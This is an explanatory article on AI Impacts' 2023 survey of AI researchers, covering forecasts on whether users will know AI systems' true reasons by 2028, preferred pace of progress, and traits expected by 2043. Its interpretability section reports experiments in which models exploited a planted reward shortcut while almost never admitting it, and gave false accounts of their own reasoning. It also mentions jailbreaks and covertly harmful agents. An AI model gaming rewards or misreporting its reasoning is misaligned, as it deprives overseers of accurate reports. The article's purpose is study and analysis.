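# What AI researchers told AI Impacts in 2023 about AI's interpretability, pace of progress and future traits

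## The survey and how its questions were put

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a recurring survey of artificial intelligence researchers about how fast AI will advance and how it will affect society. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, runs it with academics from other institutions. Katja Grace, who co-founded the group and whom Pillay (2024) profiled for TIME, has led every round, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In October 2023, 2,778 researchers took part, more than in any earlier survey of the field. Their forecasts of human-level AI and of human extinction got most of the attention, some of it hostile, as in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. In three less well-known parts of the 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked whether users in 2028 will be able to know the true reasons for an AI system's choices, what speed of AI progress would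 make respondents most optimistic, and which of eleven traits some AI systems will have by 2043.

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) explain that they surveyed AI researchers because companies, universities and governments already make decisions that depend on where AI is going, and people who work on the technology know how it has progressed so far. They add that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. Grace gives another reason in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, which is that people had often assumed nobody who works in AI worries about catastrophe, and the way to find out was to ask.

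### How AI Impacts ran it

AI Impacts' wiki page *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) and the journal article describe how the team recruited participants. The team listed about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at six leading venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the Journal of Machine Learning Research. It found email addresses for 20,066 of them. It then ran a pilot with two random groups of 1,003 people each, offering one group $50 or an equivalent donation to charity and the other no reward. The group offered the reward responded at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone, including the people in the unpaid pilot group.

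The main invitations went out on 15 October 2023, several reminders followed, and the survey closed on 24 October. 1,607 messages bounced or failed, leaving 18,459 working addresses. Of these, 2,778 people (15%) answered at least one question and were counted as respondents. About 95% of respondents finished the survey, which took a median of 16 minutes by the team's estimate. The team registered its analysis plan in advance and tested new questions in interviews with researchers and students.

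### Who received which question

To keep the survey short, AI Impacts put most questions to a random subset of respondents, between 5% and 50% of them. The results on interpretability, pace of progress and future traits therefore come from far fewer people than the 2,778 who took the survey.

| Part | Answers | Share of all respondents | Form of answer | Answers left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reasons by 2028 | 912 | 33% | Five probability bands | None |
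| Preferred pace of progress | 675 | 24% | Five speeds, or "other" | 29 "other" |
| Traits by 2043 | 649 to 667 per trait | 23–24% | Five probability bands, or "I don't understand" | 2 to 18 per trait |

In the survey's flow diagram, respondents pass through a series of stages, and at each stage a random draw gives them one of several blocks of questions. One person could therefore have received more than one of these parts only if the parts were at different stages. Grace describes the draws as uncorrelated from stage to stage, so any overlap would be by chance. The question about true reasons went to a third of respondents and the other two parts to about a quarter each, so it may have belonged to a separate draw. If so, roughly a quarter of its 912 respondents, some 220 people, also answered the pace question, and about as many answered the trait questions. Grace and colleagues report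 each part separately, but the anonymised answers are online, so anyone can count the actual overlap.

Most of the questionnaire repeated earlier rounds, but the trait questions were new. Grace and colleagues state that they asked them in 2023 and not in 2022. They introduce the questions about true reasons and about pace with the words "In 2023" and give no earlier figures for either, though they do for repeated questions. The pace question was therefore almost certainly new too, and none of the three parts has earlier results to compare with.

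### What the percentages can bear

For the question about true reasons, respondents chose among "very unlikely" (below 10%), "unlikely" (10–40%), "even odds" (40–60%), "likely" (60–90%) and "very likely" (above 90%). The questions about traits used similar labels. A respondent who thinks the chance is 12% gives the same answer as one who thinks it is 38%, so an exact average probability can't be calculated from the responses.

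One can read off the median answer, which is the middle respondent's answer when all the answers are ordered from lowest to highest. If the median is "unlikely", at least half of the respondents chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely", and the middle respondent's own estimate could be anything from 10% to 40%.

The results are also subject to sampling error, which depends on which people the random draw happened to pick. If a share *p* of *n* randomly chosen people give some answer, the standard error of that share is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and about 95% of such samples land within 1.96 standard errors of the true figure. On the question about true reasons, 61% of 912 people chose one of the two lowest bands. The standard error is √(0.61 × 0.39 / 912), or 0.016, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 3 points either way, from 58% to 64%. For a share near one half among 650 or 675 people,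 the margin is just under 4 points, and a gap of two or three points between neighbouring answers means little.

That margin of error accounts only for random sampling. Most of the criticism concerns two things it doesn't cover: any difference between people who answered and people who ignored the email, and any effect of how the questions were worded.

### Doubts about the method, and the replies

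Fifteen per cent of the people AI Impacts could reach took part. Grace and colleagues cite Hamilton's 2003 analysis of 199 surveys, in which the median response rate was 26%, but surveys sent to more than 20,000 people had a rate of about 10%. In the FAQ, Grace also compares the 15% with the 4% response rate of a similar survey by a team at University College London.

That second comparison makes AI Impacts' response rate look somewhat better than it should. *What are AI researchers worried about* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a response rate of 7.6%, since 7,595 of the 99,516 people invited started the questionnaire. A figure of 4% would come from counting only the 4,260 responses kept for analysis. AI Impacts counts anyone who answered at least one question, so 7.6% is the fairer match. That is still only half of AI Impacts' rate, and O'Donovan and colleagues offered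 no payment.

A low response rate biases a survey's results only if the people who didn't respond would have answered differently. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by keeping the invitation vague. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, but it named some of the organisers and linked to earlier rounds, so a curious recipient could have guessed that risk would come up. Of the 3,270 people who opened the survey, 492 left without answering anything. After that, people quitting could have caused little bias, because on average 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it.

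The team also looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted, and people in Asia were 84% as likely. These gaps seem to matter little for the answers about the long-run effects of human-level AI. Respondents from industry and from academia both gave a median 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, and highly cited authors answered much like everyone else.

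Grace and colleagues publish no such breakdown for the three parts, and industry researchers may have different views on how fast AI should move. If, for illustration, 30% of non-respondents work in industry, then about 18% of respondents do. If industry researchers differed from the rest by 20 points on some question, restoring them to their proper share would move the overall result by about 2 points, which is less than the sampling error. Bias from a trait that nobody can look up on a web page, such as a dislike of surveys about the future of AI, would matter more.

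People who fear AI may have been more likely to answer the survey. Grace thinks this was probably true of AI safety researchers, but that there are too few of them to drive the results. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought about it little or very little gave the same median chance of human extinction or something similar, 5%, as the whole group. This answers the concern well as far as the median goes, but the figures behind it are inconsistent. In one table in the journal article, 71% of those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" gave extremely bad outcomes a chance above 10%, which puts that group's median above 10%. Another table gives a median of 5% for the same outcomes among people who had "thought more", so the two tables can't both be right if they describe the same group.

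Grace and colleagues concede that experts often make poor forecasts about their own subject, and that answers to many questions differed so widely that few can be close to the truth. They argue that the average of many noisy guesses is still sometimes accurate. Poor forecasting skill matters for the questions about true reasons and traits, which call for forecasts, but hardly at all for the pace question, where respondents report what would make them feel optimistic.

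AI Impacts' own experiments showed that the wording of a question could greatly change the answers. The team asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half of the respondents who got this question stated how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half stated the chance that it would happen within 10, 20 and 40 years. Both formats ask for the same forecast, yet the date with a 50% chance was 17 years away in the first and 34 years away in the second. The gap was even larger between tasks and occupations. Respondents put the 50% date at 2047 when asked about automating all tasks and at 2116 when asked about automating all occupations, though these two questions also differed in other ways.

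AI Impacts deals with such framing effects by using both formats, giving them equal weight and reporting the gap. But it reports only one wording for each of the three parts, so nobody knows how much a different wording would have changed the answers. A shift roughly as large as the one seen with the dates would far exceed a margin of 3 or 4 points.

O'Donovan and colleagues object to the whole approach. In their view AI Impacts treated researchers as people with privileged access to knowledge about the future, and its "probabilistic, predictive and expert framing" sheds very little light on how diverse and uncertain researchers' opinions are. It also leaves respondents no room to describe risk in their own terms. In their own survey, in the summer of 2024, they asked what one thing most worried people about AI and let them write the answer. About 3% named existential risk, meaning a catastrophe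 on the scale of human extinction. (This does not contradict AI Impacts' figures. A person can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about misinformation.)

Grace answers in the FAQ that guessing is unavoidable, because every decision to hurry or regulate a technology already rests on a guess about its effects, and that the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unspoken guesses of whoever is in charge. Grace also asks readers to treat the numbers as rough estimates.

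The complaint that the survey hides differences of opinion is weak for these three parts, because AI Impacts published the full spread of answers. On pace, they range from "much slower" to "much faster". The complaint that the survey sets the terms of the questions and answers is stronger. Respondents had to choose among answers that AI Impacts had written, and anyone who thought the question about AI systems' true reasons was badly posed could only skip it.

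O'Donovan and colleagues also describe AI Impacts as focused on existential risk, and some critics suspect that the survey serves its funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Grace replies that money for such work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please anyone, and that much of the survey's funding went to respondents to reduce bias.

### Publication and later rounds

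Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) first published the results in January 2024 in a preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Adamczewski (2024) then reanalysed the survey's timing forecasts in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines* and released code that others can use for their own analyses. In October 2025, the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research published a revised version of the preprint, under the same title, that also reports the 2022 survey.

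AI Impacts carried out another round in 2024. In *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024*, AlexChalk (2025) asked an online forum for newer surveys, and Grace replied on 30 July 2025 that the 2024 results "should be out soon". She promised them again in the FAQ, which she wrote after the journal article had come out, and that promise was unchanged in June 2026. No results from the 2024 round or any later one seem to have appeared, so the answers of October 2023 are still the newest in the series on all three subjects.

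## Whether users will know an AI system's true reasons by 2028

AI Impacts asked 912 of its respondents whether, for "typical state-of-the-art AI systems in 2028", it would be "possible for users to know the true reasons" for a system making a particular choice. AI Impacts defined this to mean that "the AI correctly explains its internal decision-making process" and that people can understand the explanation. The choice itself doesn't have to be correct, so a system that wrongly rejects a loan application would still meet the definition if it explained correctly and understandably what led to the rejection.

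Grace and colleagues included the question because AI systems could do unnoticed harm if nobody can follow their reasoning. Their examples range from unjust bias in how a system treats people to capable AI agents that secretly pursue harm.

Most respondents thought such explanations unlikely by 2028:

| Answer | Journal article | AI Impacts' wiki |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely (below 10%) | 26% | 5% |
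| Unlikely (10–40%) | 35% | 35% |
| Even odds (40–60%) | 20% | 20% |
| Likely (60–90%) | 15% | 15% |
| Very likely (above 90%) | 5% | 5% |
| Total | 101% | 80% |

The journal's shares add up to 101% because of rounding. AI Impacts' wiki page has a clear mistake in its top line, perhaps because someone copied the figure for "very likely" into the wrong place. In the preprint, Grace and colleagues write that most respondents considered it unlikely that users would know an AI system's true reasons by 2028. This fits the journal's 61% in the two lowest bands but not the wiki's 40%. The wiki's figures add up to less than 100%, and scaling them up to 100% would still wrongly put only half of the respondents in those two bands.

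The bands still set limits on the average probability. If everyone meant the midpoint of their band (5%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 95%), the average would be

(26 × 5 + 35 × 25 + 20 × 50 + 15 × 75 + 5 × 95) / 101 ≈ 36%.

The average would be 25% if everyone meant the bottom of their band and 47% if everyone meant the top. If the people who chose "unlikely" were spread evenly between 10% and 40%, the median would be about 31%.

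As a group, the researchers gave roughly a one-in-three chance that users will know an AI system's true reasons by 2028. That is pessimistic, but it would hardly prove them wrong if users did know by then. Only about a quarter of the researchers came close to ruling it out.

Press reports made the result sound more lopsided than it was. According to PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*, only 5% "believed" that leading models would truthfully explain their reasoning by 2028. That figure counts only respondents who were more than 90% sure. Grace and colleagues reported in the preprint that 20% gave better than even odds, and the true share may be higher because someone who chose "even odds" could have meant 55%. VentureBeat got the direction right, reporting that people will often be unable to know the true reasons for an AI system's outputs, but it presented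 this as a way AI would come to puzzle humans by 2028. AI systems were already hard to understand in 2023, and respondents were judging whether that would change.

The unpublished 2024 round may well have repeated this question, since AI Impacts keeps its questions almost identical from year to year.

### What the wording leaves open

Because the question is about "typical" systems, the answer would be no if one company sold a model that gave faithful explanations but its main rivals' models did not. A faithful explanation matches the process that produced the output and doesn't merely sound plausible.

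The phrase "possible for users" excludes reasons that only a research team with full access to a model's internals could find out. Users must be able to learn the reasons, but they don't have to do so. The question also doesn't specify how often this must be possible, so it's unclear whether a system that correctly explained one choice in four, or only its easy choices, would count.

It is harder to say whether inspection by outside tools would count, because the main question is about what users can know, while its definition requires the AI to explain. Suppose a rejected loan applicant runs a separate program that reads the model's internal activity and correctly reports that the applicant's postcode caused the refusal. The applicant would know the true reason without the AI having explained it, so the answer would be yes under the main question but no under the definition. The definition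 should probably take precedence, since AI Impacts wrote it to fix the meaning. If a company built the tool into its product, so that users got the findings through the system's own answers, the answer would be yes under both.

Outside inspection matters even on the strict reading, because a correct explanation gives a user knowledge only if the user has some reason to trust it. If a model's explanations are correct four times in five, users don't really know the reasons for any particular choice unless someone can check which explanations are wrong.

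The question's two conditions, "correctly" and "in a way humans can understand", are also in tension. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, the companion to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the dangers of AI, gives the example of a car's differential, the part that lets two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds. Someone who asks how it works wants to hear about gears, and an answer about quantum fields would be true but useless. Similarly, a complete list of the numbers inside an AI model would be correct, but nobody could follow it. Any explanation that a user can follow must leave nearly everything out, and the question doesn't specify how much an explanation can omit and still be correct.

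AI Impacts probably caught outright misreadings in its test interviews, but the interviews couldn't resolve ambiguities in the wording itself. Some of the spread between "very unlikely" and "very likely" may therefore come from respondents who expected the same future but interpreted the question differently.

### Two similar questions in the survey

Elsewhere in the survey, AI Impacts asked when AI would be able to explain a machine's moves in any computer game that machines play well. The explanation has to come across "in a way that feels concise and complete to a layman". An invented reason for a move would therefore pass if it satisfied a listener who knows little about the game, though it would fail the question about true reasons. The explanation could also come from a different AI system than the one playing.

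This task isn't among the six that respondents put more than ten years away, so they gave it at least an even chance of being feasible by about 2033. "Feasible" here means only that one of the best-funded labs could build such a system within a year if it chose to. This could easily happen without users learning AI systems' true reasons. Language models that get better at writing convincing explanations move closer to doing the game task, but perhaps no closer to giving their true reasons. Users could also find false explanations harder to spot.

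In the other similar question, from a set about traits of AI systems in 2043, respondents rated how likely it was that at least some state-of-the-art systems would have the trait "can be trusted to accurately explain their actions". The median answer was "even chance", one band above the median of "unlikely" for 2028.

That difference reflects a change in scope as well as fifteen more years of expected progress. The 2028 question covers "typical" systems, while the 2043 question covers "at least some", which is a much easier condition to meet. If typical systems can explain themselves in 2028, some almost certainly can in 2043. Both changes should push the answers up, but together they moved the median by a single band. The 2043 answer is arguably the more pessimistic of the two, since at least half of the respondents gave no more than a 60% chance that even a few of the best systems would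 be trustworthy in this way by then.

The phrase "can be trusted" may have the opposite effect, because it suggests reliability over many occasions, which the 2028 question doesn't clearly require. AI Impacts could have separated these effects by asking about both typical systems and some systems for each date.

### What experiments have found

In 2023, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president in a briefing that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of opaque AI reasoning, and it later told the UK Parliament the same. *If Anyone Builds It* recounts that Neel Nanda, who runs the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replied that almost anyone doing machine learning research should have known this was false. When pressed, a partner at the firm later conceded that the claim was false. The survey results fit Nanda's view of the field. If the problem had been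 solved in 2023, far more than 5% of AI researchers should have been confident that users would know an AI system's true reasons by 2028.

Later experiments give more direct evidence. Many use reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. That working looks like what the survey question asks for, an account by the AI of how it reached its decision. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether this account is accurate. They gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at a particular answer. One hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, and another placed the answer in the question's metadata. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint was very probably the cause, so a faithful account would have to mention it.

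Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases on average, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in 39%. Further training on hard problems raised the rate at first, but it levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. The team also trained models on tasks with a planted shortcut that earned full marks for wrong answers. The models learned to use the shortcut on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six versions of the experiment they mentioned it in their written reasoning less than 2% of the time.

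These results are poor, but they come from hints that a model can use without written reasoning. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested hints that were too complicated for that. A model could use them only by working through them in writing, and its reasoning then almost always showed that it had. So written reasoning seems fairly trustworthy about influences that the model has to work through in writing, and much less so about those it can absorb without effort.

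This matters for the two kinds of harm that worried Grace and colleagues. An AI agent with a complicated harmful plan may have to write some of it down, where people can read it. But a bias against applicants from certain postcodes requires no intermediate steps, so the written reasoning may never mention it.

Models can also give a false account of how they do something as harmless as addition. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They built a more readable stand-in for parts of the model, mapped which internal features affected which others, and checked the map by changing features in the original model. They found two parallel processes, one that estimated the sum and one that worked out its last digit, which combined to give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer,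 it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

The most likely reason for the mismatch is that the model learned to explain addition from text written by people, and separately learned to do addition in whatever way worked. Nothing here suggests that it was trying to deceive. If it learned the two separately, stricter honesty training alone won't fix the problem, because a model can report its true reasons only if it has some access to them.

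If Anyone Builds It gives a similar case from December 2024. Many language models then answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9 and, if asked why, defended the mistake with more arguments. Transluce, an independent research lab, had collected data on what kinds of text most strongly activated each position in a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and used another AI to summarise the results in English. When the small model got the comparison wrong, some of the most active positions were linked to the September 11 attacks, dates and Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those activations, the model gave the right answer.

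In both cases, people found out more by looking inside the model than by asking it. That is encouraging for interpretability but discouraging for the survey's question, which AI Impacts defined as requiring the AI itself to do the explaining. Ordinary users couldn't have done this work either. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues reported that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even a short prompt could take an expert hours.

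There is some evidence that models can learn to report on their own internals. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a model's activity and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1 and its predecessor performed best, and Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), Li, Guo and colleagues trained models to describe their internal processes, using the results of interpretability experiments as the correct answers. The trained models generally explained themselves better than other models could explain them, even when the other models were more capable. Of these results, this is probably the most hopeful sign that users will know an AI system's true reasons by 2028, because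 it suggests a way to turn what researchers find inside a model into explanations the model gives its users.

Yudkowsky and Soares are far less hopeful. They guess that interpretability is between 1/50 and 1/5,000 of the way to where it would need to be to tackle the big problems in AI. They compare today's models with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, whose engineers could have explained the meaning of every number in it. The comparison illustrates well how little anyone understands about language models, but it is much too high a standard for this question. Someone refused a loan needs to know which facts led to the refusal, and could learn that without anyone knowing what every number in the model does. The fractions are also guesses by people who campaign against building more powerful AI.

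Their complaint that interpretability gets too little effort is more convincing. They guess that in early 2025 about 0.1% as many people worked on interpretability as on making AI more capable, with 0.01% as much funding. If that is even roughly right, progress by 2028 depends heavily on whether companies decide to spend more on interpretability, which AI researchers have no special ability to predict.

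### What would count as a yes

AI Impacts did not specify a test for settling the question in 2028. A fair test would have ordinary users ask the most capable systems on general sale from several companies for the reasons behind particular choices. The testers would need to know the real causes without relying on the systems' answers. They could plant the causes, as Chen, Benton and colleagues did with their hints, or trace them inside the model and confirm them by switching them off, as Transluce did with the Bible verses.

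They would also have to check that users understood the explanations. They could ask users to predict what the system would have done if the stated reason had been absent, then run that case and compare. If the stated reason for a refusal is low income, users should expect a higher income to change the result, and the result should change when the case is run. This would catch explanations that users can't follow, as well as those that are clear but false.

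The answer depends as much on how often systems must give their true reasons as on the method. If some of the time is enough, the answer was already yes in 2025, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so for a quarter of the hints. If typical systems must be right nine times in ten, including about influences that require no step-by-step reasoning, the systems tested in 2025 fell far short. Those systems are now well out of date, so their exact scores are a weak guide to 2028. But the addition example points to a problem that greater capability won't necessarily fix, and a one-in-three chance seems somewhat high under the stricter standard. It seems about right, or even low, if a tool that reads the model's internals for the user also counts.

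Testers would have to keep their planted causes secret. Otherwise a company could train its models to disclose the kinds of hints used in published experiments, and those models might score well while still leaving the postcode out of their explanations.

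## Whether AI progress should be faster or slower

AI Impacts also asked respondents what "rate of global AI progress over the next five years" would make them "feel most optimistic for humanity's future", assuming that any change in speed "affects all projects equally".

| Answer | Share | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Much slower | 4.8% | 31 |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% | 193 |
| Current speed | 26.9% | 174 |
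| Somewhat faster | 22.8% | 147 |
| Much faster | 15.6% | 101 |

AI Impacts' wiki describes these as shares of 675 responses, but that total almost certainly includes the 29 people who answered "other", whose answers Grace and colleagues left out of the results. Without them the total is 646, which is also the sum of the counts in the last column, and those counts reproduce all five percentages. A total of 675 can't produce the 4.8%, because 32 people would be 4.7% and 33 would be 4.9%. Some of the 29 may have wanted certain kinds of AI to speed up and others to slow down, which none of the five speeds allowed them to say.

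### Several headlines from the same answers

Altogether, 38.4% preferred faster progress and 34.7% preferred slower. That is a lead of 3.7 points, or 24 people. A lead has a wider margin of error than a single share, because both shares change when one person switches sides. If *a* and *b* are the two shares and *n* is the number of people, the margin is

1.96 × √((*a* + *b* − (*a* − *b*)²) / *n*) = 1.96 × √((0.384 + 0.347 − 0.037²) / 646) ≈ 0.066,

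or 6.6 points. "Faster" could really be ahead by about 10 points, or "slower" by about 3. If researchers were evenly split, more than a quarter of random samples this size would still show a gap at least this big, so neither side clearly leads.

It is still easy to get a confident headline out of these answers:

| Possible headline | Figures behind it |
|---|---|
| More AI researchers want to speed up than slow down | 38.4% against 34.7% |
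| Most AI researchers don't want faster progress | 61.6% |
| Most AI researchers don't want slower progress | 65.3% |
| "Somewhat slower" is AI researchers' top choice | 29.9% |
| AI researchers want little change in pace | 79.6% chose "current speed" or the option on either side of it |
| "Much faster" beats "much slower" three to one | 15.6% against 4.8% |

All six results are consistent with the 646 respondents, but some are less informative than they seem. The leads of faster over slower and of "somewhat slower" over "current speed" are both within the margin of error. The 79.6% combines three of the five options, so random answers would have produced 60%. The median answer, "current speed", is more reliable because only 35% of respondents chose a slower option and 38% a faster one.

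"Much faster" was about three times as common an answer as "much slower", with a lead of 10.8 points and a margin of error of 3.4. Among the moderate answers, "somewhat slower" led "somewhat faster" by 7.1 points, with a margin of error of 5.6. About as many respondents wanted faster progress as slower progress, but those who wanted it faster tended to want a bigger change. Of them, 41% wanted progress to be much faster, while 14% of those who wanted slower progress wanted it much slower.

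Scoring the answers from −2 for "much slower" to +2 for "much faster" gives an average of +0.15, with a margin of error of 0.09. This slight lean towards faster depends on treating the steps between answers as equal, though "much slower" could mean anything from half speed to a near standstill.

The Decoder's *A survey of 2778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community is* described an "undecided picture", with about 35% for slower progress and about 35% for faster, and noted that "much faster" was three times as popular as "much slower". The 35% is right for slower but too low for faster. More seriously, The Decoder presented the result as an answer to whether AI development needs a pause. People were debating a pause in 2023, after the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, but AI Impacts didn't ask about one. The closest option was "much slower",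 and even people who chose that may not have wanted AI development to stop.

### What respondents could not say

Respondents who felt most optimistic about a slower pace might not support a law to bring it about. A researcher could think that slower progress would be best but that a government strong enough to enforce it would be dangerous. Similarly, a respondent could have picked "much faster" because fast progress would be a sign that the technology was working well, without wanting developers to hurry.

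The assumption that all projects change speed equally removes one of the most common arguments against slowing down, that a careful company or country would fall behind its rivals. The 34.7% who preferred slower progress were therefore imagining that everyone slows down together. If "somewhat slower" means a tenth slower, AI would be six months behind after five years. Support for one company or country slowing down alone could be much lower. The same assumption removes a common reason for going faster. Choosing "faster" here would not help someone who wants American companies to stay ahead of Chinese ones, since the Chinese companies would speed up too.

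The phrase "all projects" presumably includes research on making AI safe, so a respondent who wanted that work to speed up and everything else to slow down had no good option except "other".

"Current speed" is the most ambiguous of the five answers, because AI progress seemed to be accelerating already. In another part of the survey, Grace and colleagues asked researchers about progress in the area where they had worked longest, and 60% said it had been faster in the second half of their time there, while 17% said the first half. A respondent who chose "current speed" could have meant that AI should keep improving at the rate of October 2023, or that it should keep accelerating. The share of respondents who preferred less progress than the trend would have delivered was 61.6% if everyone who chose "current speed" meant a steady rate, and 34.7% if they all meant continued acceleration.

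### Agreement on safety research

Respondents agreed far more when AI Impacts asked whether society should prioritise AI safety research more or less than it does now. Of the 1,329 people who answered, 34% said "much more", 36% "more", 22% "about the same", 6% "less" and 2% "much less". In total, 70% wanted more, whereas Grace and colleagues' earlier surveys found 49% in 2016 and 68% in 2022. The rise since 2016 is too large to be sampling error, but the two-point rise since 2022 could easily be, because only 263 people answered in 2022.

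Thirty percent of the researchers didn't ask for more safety research, so TIME's profile *Katja Grace* exaggerated in reporting that they "all agree" on the need to prioritise it.

The broad definition of safety research probably contributed to the agreement. It covered any AI research aimed mainly at reducing risks rather than making systems more capable. The examples Grace and colleagues gave included making models easier to interpret, studying long-term existential risks, and policy research on how to maximise AI's public benefits. Half of the respondents also saw an example about bias in AI models, which made no significant difference to their answers. People with quite different worries could each find something in the list to support. Respondents also didn't have to say what should get less attention in return, and some would presumably benefit from extra funding.

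At least half of the respondents who wanted more safety research didn't prefer slower progress. Both questions went to random groups of the same respondents, so the results can be compared. If 70% wanted more safety research and 65.3% didn't prefer slower progress, at least 70 + 65.3 − 100 = 35.3% must have held both views, which is just over half of the 70%. By the same calculation, at least 8% wanted both more safety research and faster progress.

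These views are compatible, because the pace question is about how fast the whole field moves and the safety question is about how society divides its effort. Someone who expects great benefits from AI and also fears great harm has good reason to want the benefits soon and the dangers studied. This mix of hope and fear seems to be common. In the 2023 survey, 64% gave some chance to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao, Calice and Brossard, who classed 41% as ambivalent, meaning they saw both high risks and high benefits.

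In the preprint's abstract, Grace and colleagues mention both the disagreement over pace and the broad agreement on safety research. In the journal abstract they mention only the agreement, although they still report all the answers on pace in the article. Someone who reads only the journal abstract could easily assume that researchers who want more work on safety also want AI to slow down.

### Later surveys of researchers

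AI Impacts has not published the 2024 round of its survey, so there are no later answers to the pace question itself. Other groups have since asked researchers about halting AI research or developing AI quickly.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) ran one of these surveys for a report on the future of the field. AAAI is a scientific society whose conference was one of the six venues in the 2023 survey. According to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025), a panel of 24 researchers worked on the report between summer 2024 and spring 2025, and 475 people answered the survey. Of these respondents, 67% were from academia and 19% from companies, and about a fifth of the total were students (AAAI, 2025).

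The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reported that 70% of surveyed AI researchers opposed pausing research on artificial general intelligence (AGI) until people had methods for fully controlling such systems. AGI means AI that can match people at most tasks.

This 70% is compatible with the 34.7% who preferred slower progress in 2023, because someone who wants AI to advance somewhat more slowly can still oppose an open-ended halt. AAAI also asked about a policy, and its respondents didn't have to assume that everyone would comply. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* describes the majority as people who either didn't support a halt or thought that nobody could enforce one. Some of the 70% might therefore support a halt if they thought it could be enforced.

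Up to 30% of AAAI's respondents may have supported the halt to AGI research, a surprisingly high share compared with the 4.8% who chose "much slower" in 2023. One likely reason is that the halt would leave most other AI research alone, while "much slower" would slow every project, including the respondent's own. AAAI's respondents also had little to lose by opposing AGI research in particular. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 76% of them thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, and that 77% put designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly.

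O'Donovan and colleagues' own survey, in 2024, came closer to the pace question by asking researchers whether they agreed that "AI should be developed as quickly as possible". About 40% disagreed and 29% agreed, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025). The clear lead for those who disagreed might suggest that opinion had shifted since October 2023.

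The wording explains the difference at least as well. "As quickly as possible" is an extreme demand, and someone who chose "somewhat faster" in 2023 could reasonably reject it. Someone happy with the current speed would also disagree, so disagreeing doesn't mean wanting AI to slow down. Only 15.6% chose "much faster" in 2023, so the 29% who agreed in 2024 are, if anything, more than one might expect. People tend to agree with survey statements, which may have raised that figure. The questions and samples differ too much for the two surveys to show whether researchers changed their minds.

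In the 2024 survey, researchers who thought AGI was inevitable, about half of the total, were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Tech Brew reports that they were also more likely to see more benefits than risks in AI. *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the first report on the survey, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, lists "a sense of technological inevitability" among its main findings. These researchers' optimism about the benefits probably explains more of their preference for speed than their belief in inevitability does, because expecting something to happen anyway is a poor reason to hurry it.

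Few researchers seem to regard pace as the main problem. Of the biggest worries people named to O'Donovan and colleagues, 1.6% were about the speed of development and 1.0% about progress stalling. Faster progress could still worsen many of the other problems they named, such as job losses.

### The pace since 2023

In the journal article, Grace and colleagues mention developments from after the survey, none of which suggests that AI progress slowed. In April 2024, according to the AI Index, a yearly report on AI progress, AI still trailed people at competition-level mathematics. Three months later, DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

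On the forecasting website Metaculus, the median date for the first general AI system also moved, from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. This suggests that progress came faster than forecasters had expected, but it can't show whether AI sped up or kept to a pace they had underestimated.

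## Which traits AI systems will have by 2043

AI Impacts also asked respondents to rate the chance that at least some state-of-the-art systems would have each of eleven traits in 2043. Between 649 and 667 people rated each trait. Grace and colleagues explain that worries about AI are often tied to particular properties of future systems, and they name six kinds: alignment (whether a system pursues what people want), trustworthiness, predictability, self-directedness, capabilities, and "jailbreakability" (how easily users can get a system to break its safety rules).

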